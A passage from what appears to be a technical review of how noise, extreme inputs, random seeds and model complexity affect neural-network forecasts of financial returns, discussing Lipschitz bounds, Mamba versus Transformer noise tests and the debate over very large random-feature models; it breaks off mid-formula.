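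*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) measured the gap between the product bound and observed sensitivity for a network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. The product bound was 998, a more careful bound was 407, and the largest value on test data was 28. In a second case, the product bound was 727 and the largest measured value was 19. If the first case's ratio of product bound to measured value held for a return model, a perturbation that never moved a forecast by more than 0.01 percentage points in practice would only be guaranteed to move it by less than about 0.36 points, which is about five times a typical forecast spread of 0.07%.

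Random testing, by contrast, underestimates a network's worst-case sensitivity. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, trained 100 small networks to forecast water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. They tried ten million random pairs of inputs and also searched deliberately for the most sensitive pair. The search always found larger values, and the gap grew with the length of the input sequence. Their certified bound was less than 1% above the searched value for the shortest sequences and about 30% above it for long ones, so tight guarantees are possible for small networks. For everyday data errors, though, the typical slope on recent market data is more informative than any worst case.

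### Changes that grow from step to step

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's networks were recurrent, which means that they process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory h forward:

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. A change in xₜ alters hₜ, which alters hₜ₊₁, and so on, and the same matrix W acts on the change at every step. If the memory is a single number and φ is left out, W is also a single number, a, and after k steps the change is aᵏ times its original size. After 60 daily steps, the change has shrunk to 5% of its original size if a = 0.95, or grown to 19 times that size if a = 1.05.

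If W amplifies changes in this way, no single Lipschitz bound holds for sequences of every length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore added a heavy penalty during training whenever the largest stretching factor of W exceeded 1, and did not stop training until the factor was below 1. The effect of old disturbances then faded. For long sequences, the most sensitive pair of inputs that the search found differed only near the end. Without such a constraint, tanh still keeps the memory values between −1 and 1, but a tiny early difference can grow to span much of that range.

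State-space models, a newer family, use a linear update instead,

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

and calculate the output as C hₜ, with nonlinear layers between several such blocks. What matters over many steps is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If it is above 1, some changes grow exponentially. If it is below 1, all changes eventually fade, though they may grow for a few steps first.

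Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, worked out what this means for Spacetime, a state-space forecaster. Spacetime has an encoder, which processes past values, and a decoder, which produces the forecasts. To forecast several steps ahead, the decoder predicts its own next input and feeds it back in. If the nonlinear layers pass their inputs through unchanged, the forecasts are a matrix H times the ℓ past values, with entries

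H(i, j) = C̄ (Ā + B̄K̄)ⁱ × Σₖ Ā^(ℓ−1−k) B̄ C A^(k−j) B

The sum runs from k = j to ℓ − 1. Letters with a bar belong to the decoder and the others to the encoder, and K̄ is the feedback. The factors apply from right to left. Past value j enters through B, passes through k − j encoder steps and ℓ − 1 − k decoder steps, and then goes through i rounds of feedback to reach forecast i. The largest stretching factor of H is the most the forecasts can change per unit of input change.

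These matrix powers can make the effect of an input change grow exponentially. The effect can grow with the length of the history if the spectral radius of A or Ā is above 1, and with the forecast horizon if the spectral radius of Ā + B̄K̄ is above 1. A model that forecasts only tomorrow's return needs no feedback, so only the first kind of growth can occur. Both kinds can occur in a model that steps forward day by day to forecast a price three months away.

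The experiments give weaker support than the algebra. Anand and Pappas trained simplified linear predictors on a noisy sine wave, with no market data, and found that the worst-case error rose with both the history length and the horizon. But in the history test the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the rise. In the horizon test, the radius with feedback was between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 for much exponential growth. The size of the decoder's memory also appears in their bound but hardly affected the error, which was 4.04 with two numbers in memory and 4.11 with six.

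Mamba, a widely used state-space model, adds a complication by letting the current input control the memory:

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

The network calculates Δₜ and Bₜ from the current input. A large Δₜ makes the model discard older memory faster and store more of the current input. In the standard design A is negative, so the factor exp(ΔₜA) is below 1 and older memory decays. But a change in one day's input alters the value stored, the weight given to it and how much older memory remains, all at once. Anand and Pappas cite earlier work that concluded errors may explode in such models.

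### Extreme inputs

The first-order rule covers small changes, but market inputs have fat tails and sometimes fall far outside the training data. Clipping inputs during data preparation prevents such extreme values. If an input is not clipped, the network's response to an extreme value depends on the type of unit it uses.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly becomes linear outside the range of its training data, along any straight line out from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against overstating this result, because the theorem covers only ReLU networks. A ReLU network of any depth has a finite number of linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any such line, though this simpler argument doesn't show that it does so quickly.

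Such a network's forecast keeps changing in proportion to the input, even when the input is extreme. If the outermost slope is 0.07 percentage points per standard deviation, a fall of twenty standard deviations, about the size of the October 1987 crash, moves the forecast by 1.4 percentage points, twenty times its normal spread. The outermost slope is also unreliable because it is fitted to the few most extreme days in the training data.

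Units that saturate, such as tanh, limit how far an input change can move the forecast. If the forecast is 0.07 × tanh(x), it never goes beyond ±0.07%. In a larger network whose last hidden layer uses tanh, the forecast cannot exceed the sum of the absolute output weights plus the constant term. As with clipping, the drawback is that a fall of five standard deviations and one of twenty produce almost the same forecast.

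A theorem in *Quant GANs* (Wiese, Knobloch and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general limit. For any network g with a finite Lipschitz constant L,

‖g(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ + ‖g(0)‖

For a Lipschitz network g, ‖g(x)‖ is at most a constant plus a multiple of ‖x‖, so if the average of ‖x‖ᵖ is finite, the average of ‖g(x)‖ᵖ is too. When the inputs have tail exponent α, the average of ‖x‖ᵖ is finite for every p below α and infinite for every p above it. A Lipschitz network therefore cannot produce forecasts with fatter tails than its inputs.

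Wiese and colleagues wanted to generate artificial returns from Gaussian noise, but the theorem meant that these would have thinner tails than real returns. They solved the problem by training on returns transformed to have thinner tails. For a forecaster, the theorem is mildly reassuring, but it does not rule out very large forecasts. A ReLU network with outer slope s gives a forecast above y whenever the input is above roughly y/s. With a tail exponent of 3, doubling the slope therefore makes forecasts above any given high level about eight times as frequent. If the inputs include unclipped order flow, for which Abolghasemi and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.62, the forecast can have infinite variance even though the network's Lipschitz constant is finite.

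Some networks, such as Mamba, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply several functions of the input. These products can have fatter tails than the input. For example, squaring a variable with a tail exponent of 3 gives one with an exponent of 1.5. Clipping or normalising the inputs beforehand prevents this.

### Noise tests on financial forecasts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba with a Transformer, which relates every day in the window directly to every other day instead of carrying a memory forward. They used daily data on fifty large US companies from 2004 to 2025. Each model took 60 days of inputs, such as returns, volatility, trading volume and economic series, and forecast the return over the next five days. The team clipped the scaled inputs at ±5 standard deviations, so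 the test does not cover the most extreme values.

They then added Gaussian noise to the inputs of the trained models. The table gives Mamba's mean squared error and the implied forecast noise, calculated as the square root of the increase in squared error. This calculation is correct if the change in the forecast is unrelated to the original error.

| Standard deviation of input noise | Mamba's mean squared error | Implied forecast noise |
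|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00184 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.00227 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.00366 | 4.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.01169 | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.03253 | 17.5% |

The forecast noise grows almost in proportion to the input noise up to 0.25, as the first-order rule predicts. Five-day returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3%, so input noise of 0.1 moved Mamba's forecasts as much as prices typically moved over five days. The Transformer's error barely changed over the same range, going from 0.00183 without noise to 0.00187.

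Roy and colleagues also used a gradient-based perturbation, which moves every input up or down by the same small amount, using the gradient to choose the direction that increases the error. At a size of 0.1, it raised Mamba's error to 0.03138, seventeen times the original, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 only doubled it. The Transformer's error rose to 0.00341, a little less than double its original value.

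The team warns against concluding that the Transformer is the better model. Neither model had any skill at forecasting returns (out-of-sample R² was about −0.8%), so the team interprets only the shape of the decline. A model that had learned to give nearly the same forecast every day would also look steady in this test.

The Transformer's forecasts may not have been steady. If they contained no information, an R² of −0.8% implies a spread of about √0.008 × 4.3%, or 0.4%. The 2% rise in the Transformer's squared error at the highest noise level implies forecast noise of about 0.6%, enough to reverse roughly a third of the signs. For Mamba, the lowest noise level would already have reversed about 44% of the signs, close to the 50% expected by chance. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they show that squared error is a poor measure of sign changes when returns are mostly unpredictable.

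The next table makes the same calculation for a well-calibrated model with an R² of 0.5%.

| Forecast noise relative to forecast spread | Signs reversed | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 35% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 13% |

A quarter of the signs can reverse while the error rises by half a percent, which an ordinary accuracy test would hardly notice.

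Errors are more informative when the target is a price level, because past levels explain much more of it. In *Signals, Concepts, and Laws*, Ma, Gao and Tran (2025) tested forecasts of exchange rates 96 days ahead, using daily rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. Their model, DORIC, is a Transformer that must pass all its information through five quantities, including the recent average, latest change and recent volatility. They added Gaussian noise to the test inputs, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the series, and compared DORIC with two older Transformers.

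| Model | Mean squared error without noise | Ratio of noisy to original error | Implied increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORIC | 0.051 | 1.09 | 0.005 |
| FEDformer | 0.183 | 1.53 | 0.10 |
| LogTrans | 0.968 | 1.49 | 0.47 |

DORIC was clearly the steadiest of the three, probably in part because it uses averages. Averaging 25 days reduces independent noise to a fifth. The ratios are misleading for the other two models. The noise added almost five times as much error to LogTrans's forecasts as to FEDformer's, and LogTrans has a slightly lower ratio only because its error was so large to begin with.

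The noise test also can't show how the networks compare with a simple linear formula based on past values, because Ma and colleagues did not include the formula in that test. Without noise, its error was 0.082, lower than that of every network in their comparison except DORIC.

### A general measure of robustness to noise

A single noise level or a single random draw can give an unrepresentative result. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that deals with both problems. For noise of size σ, it is the smallest value θ for which

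P(mean squared error with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

One method for measuring robustness adds Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs, scaled to σ times each input's standard deviation, and calculates the error over the whole test set. It repeats this many times and, with α = 0.05, takes the error level that 95% of the results do not exceed. Dividing that level by the error without noise and plotting the ratio for σ from 0 to 1 gives a curve called the robustness curve. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any type of model.

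One useful number from the curve is the noise level at which the error doubles. With noise in every numerical input, this level was 0.05 for a network that predicted US cancer death rates, 0.15 for one that recognised handwritten digits and 0.30 for one that diagnosed breast cancer. For a heart-disease network, the error had not quite doubled even at σ = 1. Levene and Harris tested the measure on these four data sets and one on flu vaccination rates, but not on market data.

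An overall index combines the curves, but it is harder to interpret. It ranks the cancer-death network as the most robust of the five, although that network's error doubled at the lowest noise level. The index rescales the curves to the same height and compares only their shapes, so it doesn't reflect that this network's curve was by far the highest.

For return forecasts, a doubling of the error would be a much too late warning. With an R² of 0.5%, the error would double only when the forecast noise was about 14 times the forecast spread, and by then noise would be reversing 48% of the signs. Levene and Harris give a second formula that suits returns better, the mean squared difference between the forecasts with and without noise. Its square root, divided by the forecast spread, is the ratio N / S in the sign-flip formula. They add that measuring robustness makes no sense for a model that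 fits its data badly. Many return models would probably not meet this condition of a good fit.

### When a steep forecast is right

High sensitivity can be appropriate, because some true relations are steep. If only 100 shares remain on offer at the best sell price, a modest purchase can use them up and move the price, so a good short-term forecast should react strongly to small changes in that number. It should barely react to the same changes when 50,000 shares remain. A no-change forecast of a price level copies the latest price, including any error in it, and is still more accurate than many elaborate models.

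A forecast can be steep without its sign flipping more often under noise. Suppose the average return is +0.07% when some input is above its mean and −0.07% when it is below. The correct forecast then jumps at the mean, where its slope is infinite, but noise of a tenth of the input's standard deviation reverses only 3.2% of the signs, the same as for a straight line that crosses zero at the mean. The function sin(5x), where x is the input's distance from its mean in standard deviations, flips four times as often because it crosses zero many times. Replacing the jump with a gentle slope would make forecasts near the mean less accurate and their signs no more stable.

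Levene and Harris mention the related objection that limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts the relations a network can represent. Small input errors are also a weak argument for flatter forecasts in general. If a return depends linearly on an input with slope β, and the recorded input contains independent noise with a tenth of the true input's standard deviation, the slope that minimises the squared error is β / (1 + 0.1²), only 1% lower than β. The best slope falls to half of β only when the noise has the same standard deviation as the true input.

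## How noisy training data make fitted models differ

Noise disturbs the forecasts of a finished model. It also affects the weights that training produces, so two networks with the same design can forecast opposite returns for the same share on the same day.

### Noise in the predictors

Suppose the true value of a predictor is x but the database records w = x + e, where e is independent noise that averages zero. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) gives this as the classical measurement-error model. If the target changes by β for each unit of x, a regression on the recorded values finds a smaller slope,

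β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(e))

because the noise adds to the variance of w but not to its covariance with the target. With a true slope of 1, a predictor variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fitted slope is 0.8.

This is also the best slope for forecasting. With a slope of b and a noise variance of v, the noisy predictor adds

(1 − b)² + b²v

to the squared error. That comes to 0.20 for a slope of 0.8 and 0.25 for the true slope of 1.

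The fitted slope becomes a problem when the noise changes after training. If the noise variance rises to 1, the best slope is 0.5 and its error is 0.50. A model that keeps the slope of 0.8 has an error of 0.68, which is 0.18 higher. A fall in noise does less harm. Even if the data become clean, the error from keeping 0.8 is only 0.04 above that of the best slope.

A return model that would have an out-of-sample R² of 0.5% with perfect data has an R² of 0.4% at the original noise level. After the noise rises, the R² is 0.25% with the best slope for the new noise level and 0.16% with the old slope. A firm can easily end up with noisier data in forecasting than in training by accident, for example if it trains on corrected accounting figures but has to forecast from the first published ones.

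In a model with one input, the old slope makes every forecast 60% too large but doesn't change its sign. With several inputs, the old weights can change the sign of some forecasts. Suppose two vendors estimate the same quantity, which has a variance of 1, and their errors have variances of 0.25 and 1. The best weights are 0.67 on the more accurate vendor and 0.17 on the other. If the vendors' error levels later swap, the old weights give a mean squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.17 for the new best weights. If everything is Gaussian, the old and new weights give forecasts with opposite signs 17% of the time.

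*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) makes the general point that the best possible prediction depends on how each period or institution records the underlying state, so a new measuring device can change the right model even if the world stays the same.

### Networks trained on noisy inputs

Neural networks have no such simple formula, but experiments show a similar effect. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers and LSTMs on strings of zeros and ones. They calculated the correct answer from each original string, then randomly flipped some of its bits before giving it to the network. After training, they tested the networks on strings with no flipped bits.

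The Transformers did well when the answer was the majority value of five particular bits in a string of 20 or 40. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 Transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But when the answer was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, the Transformers typically failed on clean strings, even though their accuracy on noisy validation data was nearly the best possible.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 25%. When a network receives 111, the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%. "No" is therefore the best answer to every noisy string, including 111, but a network that always gives it is wrong on one of the eight possible clean strings. Peters and colleagues found that the best function under noise is rarely more sensitive to its inputs than the true one,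 and that Transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions anyway.

These experiments used no market data. A return model normally forecasts from inputs as noisy as those it was trained on, so the simpler function may be the right one for it, just as 0.8 was the right slope. But the results suggest that a firm that cleans up its live data feed should retrain on equally clean history, and that a validation set with the old noise will not reveal the need to retrain.

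### How a few extreme returns can decide the fit

Noise in the returns themselves is much larger. For a regression line through zero, the slope that minimises the squared error is

b = Σxr / Σx²

where x is the input and r the return that followed. Take 1,000 days on which Σx² is 1,000 and Σxr is 70, with returns in percent, so that the slope is 0.07. Now add one day whose input is −5, after a crash, and on which the market rebounds by 10%. The slope falls to (70 − 50) / 1,025, or about 0.02. A rebound of 14% would bring it to zero, and with anything larger the slope turns negative, which reverses every forecast the model makes.

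Fat tails make such days a regular part of the data. Under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the move that occurs once in 1,000 days is about 7.5 standard deviations. Its square is about 56, so that day supplies nearly 6% of the total squared variation in a 1,000-day sample. Under a Gaussian distribution, the once-in-1,000-days move is about 3.3 standard deviations and supplies about 1%.

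In training, each observation changes a network's weights in proportion to its error, r − f. A flexible network can limit the effect of an extreme observation by changing its forecasts only for inputs close to the extreme one. Its ordinary forecasts then stay much the same, but its forecasts after the next crash depend on the return that happened to follow the last one.

Some researchers train networks to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, rather than to minimise squared error. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 types of network and 15 years of daily futures data. This objective limits the effect of any single day. Over 252 trading days, the larger one day's gain or loss, the closer it pushes the annualised ratio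 to +1 or −1, whereas its squared error grows without limit. One day can still matter a great deal. A strategy that averages 0.04% a day gains about 10% over a year, so a single 10% loss brings its ratio to roughly zero.

Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues point out that forecasting networks are usually tested on data such as weather and traffic, which have strong seasonal patterns and little noise, unlike returns. The model rankings from those tests did not hold for returns. Several widely used Transformers and state-space models did worse than a simple autoregression, which forecasts from the latest value with a fixed coefficient. An LSTM combined with a component that reduces the weight of uninformative inputs performed best.

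The team suggests that Transformers are prone to overfitting outliers because they carry no running memory. The comparison doesn't isolate this explanation, because the networks differ in many other ways and all the markets share problems besides outliers.

### The case for more parameters than observations

The traditional remedy for noisy data is a small model, because fewer parameters leave less freedom to fit noise. But Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are.

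Their main test forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 predictors, including interest rates, dividend yields and the previous month's return. They turned these into thousands of inputs called random Fourier features. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the features. Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* that this amounts to a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay fixed at their random values. The largest version fitted 12,000 features to 12 months of data, so the ratio of parameters to observations, c, was 1,000.

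Such a model performs very poorly near c = 1, where the number of features is close to the number of training observations. At c = 1, only one set of weights fits the training returns exactly, and those weights can be huge. With more features, many sets fit exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

If a model is trained on a single month with a return of 2%, and every feature equals 1 that month, a model with one feature needs a weight of 2 to fit the return exactly. With four features, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 each. If each feature is +1 or −1 at random in a new month, the forecast has a standard deviation of 2% with one feature, 1% with four and 0.2% with 100. Adding features shrinks the forecasts, so the error falls again after its peak, a pattern known as double descent.

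In Kelly and colleagues' theory, a larger model also approximates the unknown true relation better, so its expected trading profit keeps rising with size. In the market data, the most complex model had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and its gain over holding the market was statistically significant (t = 2.9).

Kelly advises using the largest model one can compute, preferably with a penalty on large weights. This advice applies only to features built from plausibly relevant predictors, and the result behind it assumes that smaller models leave out something relevant. Lecture slides by Yang (2025), *Virtue of Complexity*, show that if the model already contains exactly the right signals, the theoretical Sharpe ratio falls as complexity rises. Kelly replies that no real model is ever correctly specified.

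The performance of such a model doesn't depend on size alone. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the 2024 results show no further benefit beyond c = 10 in theory and c = 50 in the data. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) used 180 months of data to build portfolios and found that a method that selects a few features outperformed one that uses them all only when c exceeded 1,000, which meant more than 180,000 features.

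### The objections to very large models

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that double descent is not evidence of a signal. The one-month example above illustrates why, since the forecasts shrink whether or not the features are related to returns. In their tests on the same market data, the error fell as they added features beyond c = 1, but a plain historical average was more accurate at every model size.

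They also question whether the large models are complex in any useful sense. They measure complexity by the effective degrees of freedom, which is how strongly the fitted values respond to the training returns. A model with 1,000 features and an extreme penalty on their weights has about one effective parameter, the average return, while a model with 15 features and no penalty has 16.

The original tests left out the constant term for the average return. Guo and colleagues found that when they centred the features on zero, the model's ability to time the market disappeared. They conclude that the standard predictors contain no real information. The proof behind this conclusion assumes that observations are independent, which is not true of market data. A very weak signal would also be hard to distinguish from no signal in windows of one to ten years.

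Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the 12,000-feature model does. Whenever a model of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the training returns. With many random features, the weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to the current ones,

similarity = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors. Most of the predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. When the predictors are volatile, the distances grow and all the weights shrink. The result is a momentum strategy, which buys after gains, with smaller positions in volatile times.

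Nagel then built this strategy directly. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides by the recent variance of the predictors. Its information ratio (return beyond the market's per unit of risk) was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model. After Nagel adjusted for the simple strategy, about two-thirds of the large model's excess return disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

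Nagel ran two further tests of whether the large model had learned that momentum is profitable. In one, he added an artificial component to the market's returns so that gains tended to reverse. The model still followed momentum, and its information ratio was −0.19. In the other, he randomly reversed the signs of the monthly surprises in each predictor, which destroys most of the predictors' information but preserves how slowly they change and when they are volatile. The ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

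The second test is more convincing. In the first, the loss was not quite significant at the 5% level (t = −1.8), and the artificial component had random shocks with a standard deviation of 10% a month, larger than the market's usual moves.

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) raise the objection most relevant to noisy inputs in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World*. According to a summary by the Oxford-Man Institute, a finance research centre at Oxford, they show that both R² and the Sharpe ratio fall steadily as noise in the predictors grows. When the model includes only some of the relevant predictors, portfolio performance peaks at a certain level of complexity and declines beyond it.

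Nagel's similarity formula shows how strongly noise can affect a model with many random features. If each of 15 predictors has a standard deviation of 1 and today's values contain independent errors of 0.1, the typical d² between today's true and recorded predictors is 15 × 0.01, or 0.15. The similarity of an otherwise identical month then falls from 1 to 0.74. With errors of 0.3, it falls to 0.07, so the model treats the two months as almost unrelated.

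### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud answered the critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (July 2025, revised November 2025). They maintain that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They also distinguish "nominal" complexity, the number of parameters, from "effective" complexity, and discuss limits to learning, the subject of the later bound by Chen and colleagues. Yang's slides summarise the July version's replies to individual critics.

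They reply to Cartea and colleagues that any model breaks down with enough added noise, and that results from artificially disturbed data contradict those from real data. This is a fair defence of the original findings, which already reflect any noise in the real predictors. It is a weaker answer for a firm whose data may get worse, because added noise imitates that situation.

Kelly and Malamud's main evidence against Nagel is a placebo test. They generated artificial predictors that changed as slowly as the real ones and had the same correlations, but were unrelated to returns. With these predictors, the model lost its forecasting ability. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could not adjust its positions to volatile times. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the performance comes from the timing of the predictors' volatility.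 Kelly and Malamud could still count that timing as information, and Nagel accepts that volatility itself may help to forecast returns.

They also describe Nagel's simple strategy as a "distillation" of the complex model. That description fits equally well whether the model learned the strategy from the data or the method produced it automatically. Nagel's sign-reversal test favours the second explanation for 12-month windows.

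Another critic, Buncic, averaged the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance and found that simple models then did better. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many simple models creates a complex one. Their reply is reasonable, and it shows that the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a complex model.

Nagel doesn't reject large models in general. A model trained on 30 years of data on thousands of stocks can draw on similar cases from other companies and decades, and the evidence for it looks more like real learning. The case for the 12-month market-timing model is much weaker.

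Large random-feature models are stable across random draws of their features. Nagel found that with 12,000 features, the weights on past returns hardly differed between draws. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, which uses 600 features, notes the need to average over many draws, usually several hundred. However, a model can give the same forecast for every draw without having learned anything from the data.

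### Measuring disagreement between seeds

Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, show exactly how much retraining disagreement costs in accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains the same model M times, changing only the seed or the split of the data. With the no-change forecast as the benchmark, the average R² of the M models is

R² = 2ag − g² − u

Here g is the size of the average forecast relative to the size of the returns, and a is how closely its direction matches theirs, from −1 to 1. The last term, u, is the mean squared difference between each model's forecasts and the average forecast, divided by the mean squared return. The average forecast has an R² of 2ag − g², so using one model instead of the average lowers R² by u on average.

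The same quantities give the share of forecasts on which two of the models disagree about the direction. If the forecasts are Gaussian with an average of zero, and M is large, that share is

arccos(g² / (g² + u)) / π

The table applies both formulas to a model whose average forecast is well calibrated and has an R² of 0.5%.

| Disagreement, u | R² of a single network | Correlation between two networks | Opposite signs |
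|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.67 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 0.00% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1% | −0.50% | 0.33 | 39% |

Changing the random seed reverses one forecast in seven even when disagreement between networks lowers the R² by only 0.05 percentage points. When disagreement lowers the R² by 0.5 percentage points, each network appears to have no skill on its own, although the average of their forecasts still shows some.

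With few seeds, the measured value of u is too low because the average forecast includes part of each network's own error. With ten networks, it is about 10% too low, and multiplying by 10/9 corrects this.

Other fields often use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by their mean. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, trained several networks ten times each on retail sales, changing only the seed. For Walmart products, the median coefficient for the individual networks was between 3% and 6%, but the coefficient was above 19% for the least stable tenth of one network's forecasts.

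The coefficient of variation works badly for returns. If ten networks' forecasts average 0.01% with a standard deviation of 0.05%, the coefficient is 500%, and if the average is zero, it is undefined. To avoid this problem, Klee and Xia replaced negative forecasts with zero and rounded the rest to whole units. That makes sense for counts of goods but would turn almost every return forecast into zero. For returns, u and the share of opposite signs are more useful.

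### What a test with different seeds leaves out

Seeds account for only part of the disagreement. Even a linear regression, which uses no seed, depends on the sample. If it has P inputs and T independent observations, and the unpredictable part of returns has a standard deviation of σ, sampling error gives its forecasts a standard deviation of roughly

σ × √(P / T)

In a linear regression with 20 inputs, fitted to ten years of daily data (2,500 observations) with daily moves of 1%, noise in the training data typically shifts a forecast by 0.09%. If the R² is 0.5%, the predictable part of the daily move has a standard deviation of only 0.07%. Two such regressions, trained on separate decades with the same underlying relation, would forecast opposite directions 37% of the time.

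Ten networks trained on the same sample share most of the error caused by noise in that sample, so their forecasts can agree closely and all be wrong. To measure this error, researchers also have to vary the sample, for example by leaving out different years or drawing months at random with replacement.

Published results can also hide disagreement between seeds. For each network, Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues combined the ten seeds with the lowest validation loss, so their results do not show what a single randomly chosen seed would have earned. They did check that their best model remained stable when they combined fewer seeds.

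Design choices also make fitted models differ. Two teams with the same data may reasonably choose different inputs, targets, training windows and types of model. Lalwani and colleagues compared 1,152 strategies that differed in such choices. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, trained more than 1,000 models to rank stocks. Buying each model's highest-ranked stocks and shorting its lowest-ranked ones earned between 0.13% and 1.98% a month, depending on the model. The variation due to design was 59% larger than the usual standard error, which reflects only sampling error, so a confidence interval for one model's profit leaves out more uncertainty than it includes.

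### Model size and the length of the training window

The length of the training window deserves particular attention, because a longer window reduces noise but brings in older data, from a market that may have worked differently. Song and Ding worked out this trade-off for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. In the simplest case, the part of the error that depends on the window length h is

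V/h + Q × ((h + 1)/2)²

where V measures the noise, Q is the squared amount by which the true relation drifts each period, and (h + 1)/2 is the average age of the data. The error is smallest when

h² × (h + 1) = 2V / Q

so the best window grows only with the cube root of the noise. If it is 100 months, eight times as much noise lengthens it to about 200 months, and doubling the speed of drift shortens it to about 63.

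A more complex model usually has a larger V and so needs a longer window, which exposes it to more drift. Changing the window alone can therefore change which of two models is better. Song and Ding found such reversals when they compared 14 linear, tree-based and neural models on industry portfolios and a large set of individual stocks. When complex models did worse than simple ones, the main reason was that their forecasts became too large for the information they contained. Averaging over seeds would not have solved this, because it removes u but leaves g unchanged.

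*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* derives a similar result for a much wider range of models. It splits the limit on a model's error into three parts, which come from an overly simple model class, too small a sample and outdated data. Its adaptive method compares candidate models in pairs, choosing a stretch of recent data separately for each comparison, and eliminates the losers.

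On the US industry portfolios, the method's R² against the no-change forecast was 14% higher in relative terms than that of the best fixed window. The monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on its forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33.

The gain was clearest in the recession around the Gulf War, when the method's R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for all the medium and long windows. Choosing the window adaptively helped much less in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, when the method's R² was less than one percentage point above that of the best long window.

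## Pretrained time-series models and language models as forecasters

A firm can also forecast with a network that another organisation has trained on other data. Everyone who uses the same version has the same weights, so retraining doesn't cause their forecasts to differ until the developer releases a new version. The forecasts still depend on the inputs, and they also reflect patterns learned from data that may be very different from market returns.

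### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

Developers train a pretrained time-series model on a large collection of series from many fields, such as energy use, sales and weather. To forecast a new series, the user enters its recent history, called the context. The model typically cuts the context into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a Transformer whose weights stay fixed. For each future step, it usually produces several quantiles, such as the value the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. The 50% quantile, or median, serves as the forecast.

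Pretrained time-series models work well on many kinds of data. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports results on GIFT-Eval, a public collection of forecasting tasks. Moirai 2.0, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 all had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline in the comparison.

Returns are harder because even pure noise contains apparent patterns. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* describes pretraining as a prior, meaning an expectation about which patterns are likely before any new data arrive. A simple example shows what a wrong prior does. Suppose a forecast is φ times the latest return, where φ is the correlation between successive returns. In 400 returns of pure noise, the measured φ has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05. If the prior says that φ averages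 zero across series with a standard deviation of s, the best estimate is

measured φ × s² / (s² + 0.05²)

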